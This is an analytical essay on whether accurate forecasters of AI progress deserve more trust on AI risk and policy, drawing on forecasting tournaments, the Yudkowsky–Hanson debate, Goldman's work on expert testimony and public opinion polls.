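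One current account of AI progress is that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Whoever chose 2024 as the start of this faster trend had already seen the figures, so the trend's fit to 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence for it, and its fit to later months is stronger evidence. Todd's discount for company leaders' deadlines was also fitted to results that were already known.

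Sceptics do the same when they explain each success after it happens. It is plausible that AI does well in mathematics because computers can check the answers. This explanation supports a sceptical view more strongly if the sceptic said beforehand which problems AI would solve and which it wouldn't, as Marcus says he roughly did.

Passing off an explanation as a prediction is worse than offering it as an explanation. *State of the field*, a review of this debate, considers a scientist who gathers data and then pretends to have predicted them. It quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner, who compared this to fabricating experimental results. People can also do it without meaning to. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people remember having been right when they were not, so only what a forecaster wrote at the time should count.

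### The claim under stricter rules

The simplest protection is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results. For his 2022 review, Luu took his from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that all of them had poor records. The tournament that began in 2022 also chose its forecasters in advance, and both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

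A group chosen before the result is known can still be unrepresentative. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt suggested that experts beat general forecasters in the second year of his contest because experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right. They had probably also put in more effort than the colleagues whose casual hallway remarks had given him a lower opinion of experts a year earlier. The AI Digest's respondents also volunteered, so their success shows how well interested, careful people who expected fast progress could forecast, but not what everyone with that outlook believed.

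The next protection is to count every prediction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's record shows why. He predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and said he would bet even money that England would not exist in 2000. As Luu recounts, the journalist Dan Gardner accused him of rarely admitting such errors while claiming to have predicted AIDS and global warming. But Ehrlich had predicted only that overcrowding and hunger would spread disease, and warming was one of several scenarios he had described.

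The strongest protection is to test the winners on new questions. If the 26 or so people with perfect records in the first example answer six more questions, on average about 5.6 skilled people and 0.24 guessers will get them all right. Someone with 12 correct answers out of 12 therefore has about a 96% chance of being skilled. The investment funds Ellenberg describes failed this kind of test.

Daniel Kokotajlo has come closest to being tested on new predictions after becoming known for earlier ones. His 2021 essay gave him a reputation for having seen AI's course early, and progress has since run at about three-quarters of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. His first success was probably not all luck, since a lucky guesser would have had no particular reason to come that close the second time. But the second set of predictions was still too fast, as one would expect if people had picked him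 out partly for his boldness. His next forecast deserves attention, though events will probably run somewhat behind it.

Under all these rules, the median of the AI Digest survey is still the best evidence for the forecasters. It supports step 3 for forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead, but not the larger claim that a community predicted today's AI in 2015, because that claim leaves out the earlier failures.

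The survey covered a single year in which progress was fast, so it can't fully separate good judgement from a habit of expecting fast progress. A year in which progress slowed would be a better test, because people who always expect fast progress would forecast too high on most questions, while people with good judgement would have lowered at least some of their forecasts in time.

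## Does being right about progress make someone right about risk?

Step 4 of the argument is that the judgement behind good forecasts of AI progress carries over to the questions still in dispute. The best evidence for the forecasters comes from their predictions of benchmark scores about a year ahead. To predict how useful AI will be, a forecaster must also know how closely benchmark tasks resemble real work. Predictions about jobs and economic output depend on how fast employers will change what they do. The chance of a catastrophe depends on what very capable systems would try to do and whether people could stop them. Choosing a policy requires a view of each measure's costs and who would bear them.

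People who forecast benchmark scores accurately can be less accurate about other subjects. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast test scores well but were far off on revenue and public concern. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. It also warns that the research tasks in RE-Bench give quick feedback and seldom run in parallel, unlike real AI research. A high score on them therefore doesn't show that AI can automate research.

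People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date of about 2031 for AGI while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, was arguing that it was several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Scoring their forecasts of next year's benchmark results would not show which of them is right about that.

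### Two direct tests

The 2022 tournament asked the same people about the next few years and about the rest of the century. The median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

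Once 38 short-run questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants leaned towards either view of the long-run risks. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they did not. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament could have missed a weak link. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score based on 38 outcomes, some of which had the same cause, is also an imprecise measure of skill, and imprecision shrinks a correlation:

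observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill).

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The risk estimates are imprecise too. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less.

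The accuracy score also combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Experts were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, and they did better on AI but worse on climate technology, so the combined score could hide a link between accuracy on AI alone and worry about AI. But participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests a general outlook on danger as well as a view about AI.

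The participants were not typical of their professions. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out, and suspected that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

In the other test, Epoch AI compared AI Digest survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores were better, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

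The early group had generally forecast higher benchmark scores, so the two groups did hold different views. But 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, which means most of the "late" group expected them in the 2030s. We can learn almost nothing from the comparison about people who expect them in 2100 or never.

Neither test supports the worried or the sceptical. The tournament found that accurate forecasters don't lean towards either side, but it couldn't test whether they estimate the risk better, because nobody knows the true risk. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the danger by citing superforecasters' records on short-run questions, and someone who is worried can't prove it by citing successful benchmark forecasts.

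Two weaker findings point in opposite directions. The tournament participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is studying this skill as a possible early sign of reliability, but it has not yet shown that people who have it also forecast this century's risks accurately. By contrast, a commenter said that a few forecasters and groups who had stood out in Scott Alexander's annual contest, including Peter Wildeford, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that he shared their view.

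### Why short-run results say so little about catastrophe

In the tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the full report that a commenter on the announcement quoted. Because their predictions were so similar, the results on those indicators can provide little evidence for one side over the other.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find better questions, by looking for events before 2030 that would most change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Some put that chance at 20% and others at 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a person would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208, equivalent to nearly eight independent results that are each twice as likely on the worried view as on the sceptical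 one.

The tournament's next questions have deadlines in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Even a "yes" would mainly be evidence about when AGI arrives, because someone can expect AGI early and still think it will be safe.

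Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Ten years of survival would favour the second by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.999/0.904). If extinction happened, nobody would be left to record it. In the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, its author wrote that AI was probably not so special, and that he would not care much about forecasts from people who had never shown they were calibrated. A commenter, on similar grounds to these, asked what evidence there was that calibrated forecasters would recognise a high risk of extinction. The two points are compatible, because a lack of evidence that calibration carries over to extinction risk is not a reason to prefer an uncalibrated forecaster.

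### Right for the wrong reasons

A correct prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped produce it. Columbus expected to reach Asia by sailing west because he badly underestimated the size of the Earth. He found land roughly where he expected it, but it was a different continent, and the critics who said Asia was much further away were correct. His success was evidence that there was land to the west, but it gave no reason to trust his geography.

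Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest example of this problem. He argued early that AI would matter enormously, and he now thinks it is virtually certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give that estimate no more weight than the view of any other smart person who has thought about the subject at length.

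One of Garfinkel's examples was Yudkowsky's failed 2001 forecast of self-improving AI. Another was from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He guessed that by 2010 engineers would be able to build machines atom by atom, and thought that people would almost certainly misuse this ability, perhaps destroying the planet. He thought the way to avoid this was to develop superintelligence first. Garfinkel admitted that the example was old, but found it telling because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current belief about AI.

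Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later conceded that he had not really defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views, but he still held that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Someone may accept an idea early because they are more confident than the evidence allows.

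The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving him substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky gives his key claims a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving his figure to 45% and giving him 30% of the weight yields

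0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%,

about twice what the others believe.

Ngo's method suits a reader who is deciding which ideas to examine. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people deciding how to spend money need probabilities. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a human-made plague that would otherwise kill everyone would matter in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI were 50%, it would matter in half of them. Yudkowsky's innovation is therefore a good reason to read his arguments but a much weaker reason to adopt his estimate of the risk.

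### The debate with Robin Hanson

Starting in 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the world behind. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement", which might improve itself that much in weeks or hours. Hanson expected many projects to advance together and trade with one another. In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked some of their claims against the language models of the time by asking whose readers would have been more surprised.

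| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, lead to AI? | Almost certainly not | It looks promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or simulated human brains? | AI | Brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI projects easily share what they learn? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
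| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

Yudkowsky had thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. The review gave Hanson a slight overall lead.

Other careful readers judge the debate differently. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training models on human ratings, thought Yudkowsky's overall view had held up better, and called it crazy to suggest, as Hanson had, that human-level AI was about 300 years away. Another reader pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to make use of Cyc before it could learn from ordinary human writing. But Christiano also thought the small team in a basement looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. Neither debater had attached probabilities to most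 of these claims, so nobody can settle the disagreement by scoring their forecasts.

Garfinkel says that the classic arguments for catastrophe started with a sudden jump in one AI's abilities and built everything else on it. If so, Yudkowsky was right that AI would be important but wrong about much of the mechanism that made him think it would be deadly. This weakens the old argument but doesn't show that AI is safe. One commenter noted that an AI could destroy civilisation with a biological weapon without first outgrowing the world economy. And no one has yet seen what happens when AI does nearly all AI research.

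Hanson's record doesn't settle the question either. When the 2023 review came out, he put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. Each had foreseen something important that the other had missed, so a reader could reach almost opposite conclusions about risk depending on whose successes they relied on.

### One bit of credit

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on at least one numerical forecast. In November 2021 they discussed whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano settled on 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. Both had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's, using 16%, is 0.71 (lower is better).

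In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning a 2-to-1 update in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. He also said the result should not count for much, because neither of them had studied the question deeply, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the bet tested an intuition about a field in which he had never worked.

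Christiano expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky from a gold medal. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. So an event can make a danger look nearer without showing that the person who best predicted the event understands the danger. The two men looked for other disagreements that events would settle soon, but could not agree on another bet.

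Yudkowsky has been much less exact elsewhere. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised him for mocking Metaculus users as slow to shorten their AI timelines when he had registered no forecast of his own. Yudkowsky answered that he had implicitly predicted a further change by asking what their forecast would look like in three years. A commenter replied that almost any user would have expected the forecast to move by five years in that time. The forecast date then moved from 2036 to 2043 within 2022, and later back to 2038.

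### Diagnosis and self-fulfilling prediction

Recht, a computer scientist, objects to comparing the two groups in this way. He argues in a November 2026 essay that critics of AI diagnose what is driving the technology rather than forecast how far it will get. His examples come from a reading list he compiled in 2019. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that talk of an all-powerful AI deflected attention from engineers' unease about capitalism and the concentration of power. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski thought that AI believers in Silicon Valley were working through the list of powers that Bostrom said a rogue AI would need, such as hacking and manipulating people.

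Recht says that these critiques remain valid, and they have aged fairly well as an account of motives. AI companies have become rich and powerful while warning about the power of what they build. The critiques deserve credit on questions about who gains from AI, but people's motives for building a technology were never evidence that it would fail. Recht concedes that none of the critics on his list would have expected AI to program so well. His defence also does not cover critics such as Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron, who did make forecasts.

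Recht also argues that predictions about AI can be self-fulfilling when people ignore the diagnosis. Anthropic's 2021 pitch to investors included automating programming, and the company then did much of the work to automate it. When a builder announces that a bridge will open in 2027 and opens it on time, people praise the engineering more than the foresight.

But wanting a result has seldom been enough to get it. Yudkowsky's institute also wanted to build human-level AI, and in 2001 it announced a new programming language for the purpose, Flare, which led to nothing important. Anthropic's founders chose a method that worked. By Karen Hao's account, which henryaj quotes, Dario Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer for OpenAI's next language model, though many of his colleagues doubted the idea would work. Its success despite their informed doubts is evidence of his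 judgement, even if he also helped to build the model.

The concern that forecasts fulfil themselves matters even less for outsiders. The people who filled in the AI Digest survey had no control over FrontierMath scores. Optimistic forecasts may have attracted investment that sped up the field, but a forecaster who expected that investment was still right about the result. If forecasts did have this effect, it undermines the claim that rapid progress was inevitable.

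Leaders of AI companies can direct what their staff work on, which helps them predict their own products. They have much less control over whether employers lay people off or whether a very capable system keeps following instructions, so their success in predicting progress is weaker evidence that they are right about these risks.

henryaj's complaint is about responsibility, since some of those who feared AI helped to create it. He compares them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, urged colleagues to keep quiet about it, and later pressed the US government to build one. Szilard was right about the physics whatever one thinks of his decision. Garfinkel makes the converse point about Yudkowsky's good influence with a strange thought experiment. If Yudkowsky had published nothing and a magnetic storm had put his ideas into his readers'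 heads, his beliefs would have been exactly as accurate. Praise and blame for what someone caused do not change how well they predicted.

People who joined AI companies to make the technology safer were also predicting the effects of their own work. If they mainly started an AI race, they predicted badly, and their policy advice deserves less trust. Nobody knows what would have happened without them, so this part of their record can't be judged.

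### Interests on both sides

A forecaster's score already reflects their biases, including any excess optimism caused by money. Their interests therefore matter most on risk and policy, where there are few scores or none. Recht published his essay during a week of posts about Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which stood to make the company's staff very rich. Suppose a company with shares to sell has a 90% chance of announcing that powerful AI is close if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The announcement would then be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

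The effect of financial interests on claims about danger is less clear, so checking those claims is better than guessing at the speaker's motives. A frightening product may impress investors, but it may also attract regulators. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, because of the scrutiny this would bring. But the best reported score was 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

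Social pressure affects people who earn nothing from AI. Yudkowsky wrote an essay declaring that humanity was almost certainly doomed. Garfinkel noticed that it alarmed many readers even though it contained no substantial new argument, and he took this as a sign of how much they deferred to Yudkowsky. Fears that come from deference are not independent evidence of danger. A pioneer may also be too attached to a theory to notice when it fails.

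Sceptics have reputations to protect as well. Matthews thinks people in universities especially tend to treat any argument that needs several imaginative leaps as frivolous, so an academic who predicts something strange risks looking foolish. Someone who has mocked a colleague in public also finds it harder to agree with him later. Aaronson recalls that after he took AI seriously, people ridiculed him for failing to see that GPT-3 was just a stochastic parrot, no different from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

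People on both sides have some incentives to avoid exact forecasts. Christiano remarked after the Olympiad exchange that it is easier to confront someone with a mistake than to gloat about a win. A commenter on Jotto999's essay thought that people who warn about AI have even less to gain from naming dates, because everyone will be dead if they are right and opponents will call them cranks if they are wrong. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was already famous for predicting doom, so being vague about dates did little to protect his reputation and made his views harder to test.

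## Weighing a record against expert consensus and public doubt

Someone who accepts the first four steps of the argument still has to decide how much a good record should count when other experts, or most of the public, take a different view. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied the general form of this problem. Two people who both seem to know far more than a novice give conflicting answers, and the novice can't settle the matter from their own knowledge. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

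- the arguments the two experts give, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- the opinion of people who can judge their expertise, including the institutions that gave them degrees;
- their interests and biases;
- their past record.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices who can't answer a field's questions themselves can still check some of an expert's answers, because a question can be hard before a certain date and easy afterwards. In 2000, only someone with training could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will know. If a person keeps getting such questions right in advance, they must have some knowledge or method that the novice lacks, even if the novice never learns what it is.

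People can check some predictions about AI without expertise, just as they can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted date. They can find out, for example, whether AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. But they will never be able to simply look and see whether a model understands what it writes, so nobody can build up a record on that question.

Goldman adds that a correct answer is unlikely to be luck when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. By that standard, predicting "fast" progress was a weak test, because someone could have gotten it right by flipping a coin. The AI Digest respondents faced a harder test because they had to predict a score for each benchmark.

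Goldman says that once novices have checked a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for. Matthews similarly moves from trusting Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford to trusting the community they came from. Goldman's reasoning supports this for people who learned the same forecasting methods or whose judgement Cotra and Wildeford would recommend, but not for everyone who went to the same conferences.

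The main objection is that laypeople often can't check a record. Goldman accepts this and gives the example of a juror who can't leave the court to look up how often two expert witnesses have been right. People following the AI debate have more time than a juror, but few forecasters publish a complete list of their predictions, and scores depend heavily on who does the grading, as Ray Kurzweil's widely different scores show.

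Without a record, a novice must rely on the other kinds of evidence, which can mislead. When Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. A reader judging by credentials and interests would probably have sided with Marcus, a cognitive scientist, over a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt was right about mathematics, though he was wrong about how soon AI would replace programmers.

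Experts' interests are still worth checking. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, which would explain part of the gap. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to notice, because the experts they might consult share it too. Machine learning attracts more money when AI looks promising, and AI safety research attracts more when AI looks dangerous, so outsiders have some reason to be wary of agreement within either field.

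### When another expert's agreement counts

Goldman's best-known argument is about numbers. Suppose that an expert, X, endorses 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones. X's endorsement then favours a claim by 4 to 1. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that figure by

Once X has endorsed a claim, the strength of the evidence added by Y's agreement depends on how many times more likely Y would be to agree if the claim were true than if it were false.

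If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and Y's support adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees 90% of the time in both cases. But if Y catches some of X's mistakes, agreeing 90% of the time when X is right and 45% when X is wrong, the ratio is 2 and the two endorsements together favour the claim by 8 to 1. A few reliable people who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a much larger group. Goldman says creationists would not become more believable than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

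Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that people who follow an expert's opinion can add evidence for it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retell his example of a weather forecaster whom sensible people believe because they know the forecaster's record. Those people may be good at judging who can predict the weather even if they are bad at predicting it themselves, so their trust is evidence too. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this argument persuasive and explains how it applies to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the evidence that people are warming the planet, they would know which colleagues to believe.

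The philosopher Jennifer Lackey agrees that someone who parrots a colleague adds nothing. But she thinks a person's agreement does count if they have considered how reliable the colleague is and watched for reasons to doubt the claim, even if they depend completely on the colleague's word.

Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that agreement counts only if it could have failed to happen. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If nobody knew what he thought of her ability, his copying shows that he rates it highly, which is a reason to trust her answer a little more. But if everybody already knew that he trusted her and would copy whatever she wrote, they learn nothing new from his answer.

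Barnett's account keeps most of what Coady and Lackey wanted. Followers' trust can be evidence that a leader is reliable, but a novice should count that trust only once, not each time the followers repeat the leader's claims.

People can also be dependent in this sense without copying anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. The chance that it is male is only 50%, because the millions all used the same method.

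If forecasters agree because they all extend the same chart of AI progress, their agreement is no better evidence that the trend will continue than the chart itself.

AI researchers have shared assumptions of their own. The 2024 survey had more than 1,000 respondents, but its median forecast for mathematics was still decades too late. Researchers' opinions are also not always independent of those in the community that expected fast progress. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism, so some of their agreement with that community was predictable.

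Agreement is stronger evidence when it is unexpected. Scott Aaronson once thought superhuman AI might take thousands of years, so his change of mind is better evidence than another endorsement from someone who always expected it soon. The superforecasters who have raised their estimates of AI's importance provide similar evidence. But Aaronson and the superforecasters were all reacting to the same advances, so their changes of mind mainly show that those advances were impressive enough to persuade doubters.

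### Which experts, for which question

*What do experts know*, an essay from April 2020, warns that what people present as expert opinion often includes elements from outside the expert's field, such as values. The claim that AI companies should slow down, for example, combines a forecast of what AI will do, an estimate of the downsides of a delay and a judgement about how to weigh the two. Training in machine learning helps mainly with the forecast.

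| Question | Knowledge that helps | Record that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models grasp meaning? | Linguistics, philosophy, study of what happens inside the models | None, because people disagree about what would settle it |
| What will AI be able to do next year? | Machine learning, forecasting | Dated forecasts of test results and completed tasks |
| How quickly will AI replace workers? | Economics, knowledge of particular industries | Forecasts of adoption, hiring and output |
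| Could people control very capable AI? | Machine learning, computer security | Predictions of how models behave in new situations |
| Which risks are worth taking? | Ethics, politics, the wishes of those affected | None, because a forecast can't settle a question of values |

Emily Bender's training as a linguist is relevant to how people convey intentions and how readily they see a mind behind fluent text, but it was less help in predicting whether a network could learn to add. Geoffrey Hinton knew as much as anyone about deep learning when he advised people to stop training radiologists, but the advice also depended on things outside his expertise, such as how many scans hospitals would want and what else radiologists do.

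Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert must have mostly correct beliefs about a field's main questions. In the weak sense, an expert only needs to know the evidence and the debate thoroughly. A critic who is an expert in the weak sense may explain the research on language models very well but predict poorly what the models will do next.

The philosopher Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. Tetlock's early studies of political experts partly support this. But in the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the least accurate 3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That gap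 is ten times the one between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Knowledge, practice or effort evidently helped, although the result doesn't show which mattered most.

### What public doubt is about

A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026 found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to check whether such results depend on the question. The wording changed the numbers, partly because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

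People can dislike AI because they expect it to work, so these figures don't necessarily support the sceptics. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival.

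Most of these answers would be strange coming from people who believed that AI only mimics text and will soon stall. But the polls don't show that the public has rejected the sceptics' view of the technology, because someone could think that AI does poor work and still expect employers to replace people with it. The polls do show that public doubt is mostly about whether AI will be good for people, which few forecasts of benchmark scores address.

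The polls are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do. According to Todd, the general public and the superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent progress. Many of the 73% have presumably heard the same warnings from the same few people, and if so, their number adds little to those people's arguments. The public may have some evidence of its own about jobs. The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and people looking for their first job might notice a change in hiring before it appears in national statistics. Pew's figures don't show whether this is why their concern grew.

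People's wishes matter in deciding which risks to accept, even if their forecasts are poor. A forecaster with a perfect record would still have no special right to decide how much unemployment other people should accept in return for faster medical research.

Philosophers disagree about whether public trust partly makes someone an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, objects to the view that a person has expert authority only if the public regards them as reliable, and argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disputes between experts. Whichever view is right, voters can choose who makes AI policy, but their choice won't make that person's forecasts more accurate.

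### What the tournament is worth as evidence

The 2022 tournament gives actual figures for how far results can favour one group over another. Multiplying the experts' likelihood ratios over the superforecasters on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad, as if the results were independent, gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

All four results came from one underlying surprise, so they count as one piece of evidence. At the typical ratio of 2.8 (the fourth root of the combined ratio, 65), that evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress would now be about 75% sure that the experts had it. Counting the four results separately would make the reader about 98% sure.

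The ratio is probably between these extremes and nearer the lower one. If the correlation between the questions is 0.5, four questions count as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio is about 5 to 1.

This calculation is an illustration, because the probabilities describe whole groups whose members disagreed widely. It also compares the groups only with each other. If someone had given each of the four results a 60% chance, the same multiplication would favour that person over the experts by about 65 to 1, as much as it favours the experts over the superforecasters.

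It is still not fully clear why the people with the best general forecasting records did worst on AI. A likely explanation is that superforecasters earned those records on short-run questions where little usually changes, so they did well by expecting little change. That habit leads to poor forecasts when test scores can double within a year.

An overall score can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose a forecaster has answered 200 questions with an average Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better, but averaged 0.60 on the five questions about fast-moving technology. Leaving out those five would improve the average only to 0.14, so a reader who saw only the overall score would not suspect a problem.

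A forecasting record therefore matters most when it covers the same kind of question over a similar length of time. But such records are short, and a good forecaster can look bad by chance on five answers. A long general record is still useful when the specific one is tiny. Knowledge of a field can't replace either record, since the experts who were more accurate on AI were less accurate on the cost of hydrogen.

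### More weight without deference

Suppose that a group with a better record on AI gives some event a 60% chance, and another group gives it 10%. A reader can combine the two forecasts with a weighted average:

combined forecast = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 10%,

where w is the weight on the first group. One way to choose w is to set it to the chance that the first group has the better picture of the subject. For a reader who began with no preference, the likelihood ratio then fixes the weight.

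| How far the record favours the first group | Weight on the first group | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 48% |
| 5 to 1 | 83% | 52% |
| 65 to 1 | 98% | 59% |

A record that favours the first group by 3 to 1 raises the reader's forecast from 35% to 48%, which might well change a decision. The result is 12 points below the first group's own forecast because the second group's forecast still counts. At 65 to 1, the reader almost fully adopts the first group's view. Treating four results of a single surprise as independent evidence can thus turn a reasonable increase in trust into near deference.

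Deference also changes how a person treats other reasons. Alexandra says an authority's opinion gives a layperson a "pre-emptive reason", one that replaces the layperson's existing reasons. Someone who defers to the first group says 60% and stops considering the second group's evidence, whereas someone who only gives the first group more weight would change the forecast again if the second group found something new. Alexandra notes that people especially resist deference on moral questions. When a person makes a hard moral choice on a wiser friend's advice, others still hold that person responsible, not the friend.

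The weights in the table also assume that the record is relevant to the event. Suppose the reader thinks there is only a 40% chance that accuracy about benchmarks carries over to the event, and would otherwise weight the groups equally. The weight on the first group is then 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%, and the combined forecast is 40%, only five points higher than if the reader had ignored the record. The adjustment should be even smaller for the risk of catastrophe, where the available tests found no sign of a link.

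Averaging forecasts works better when forecasters disagree than when they agree. Barnett considers two students who each get five out of six logic questions right. If they work independently and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are 25 to 1, or about 96%. Averaging their reliabilities would give only 83%. Likewise, two forecasters who reach the same conclusion from separate evidence deserve more confidence than either does alone.

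### Judging the arguments directly

A reader might prefer to ignore reputations and examine the arguments. This is the only option on questions such as meaning, where there is no record to consult. Doing so can also reveal why a forecast might fail, which a forecaster's score can't. Someone who understands that a trend depends on growing investment, rather than just that it has held so far, knows to watch the investment.

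Readers can check some claims without special knowledge. For example, anyone could have found the double-counted days in Ed Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue by checking a calendar. Most readers can't check other claims, even when they understand every word. Judging whether a training method will keep a model honest in untested situations requires interpreting technical evidence, and specialists disagree about how to do that.

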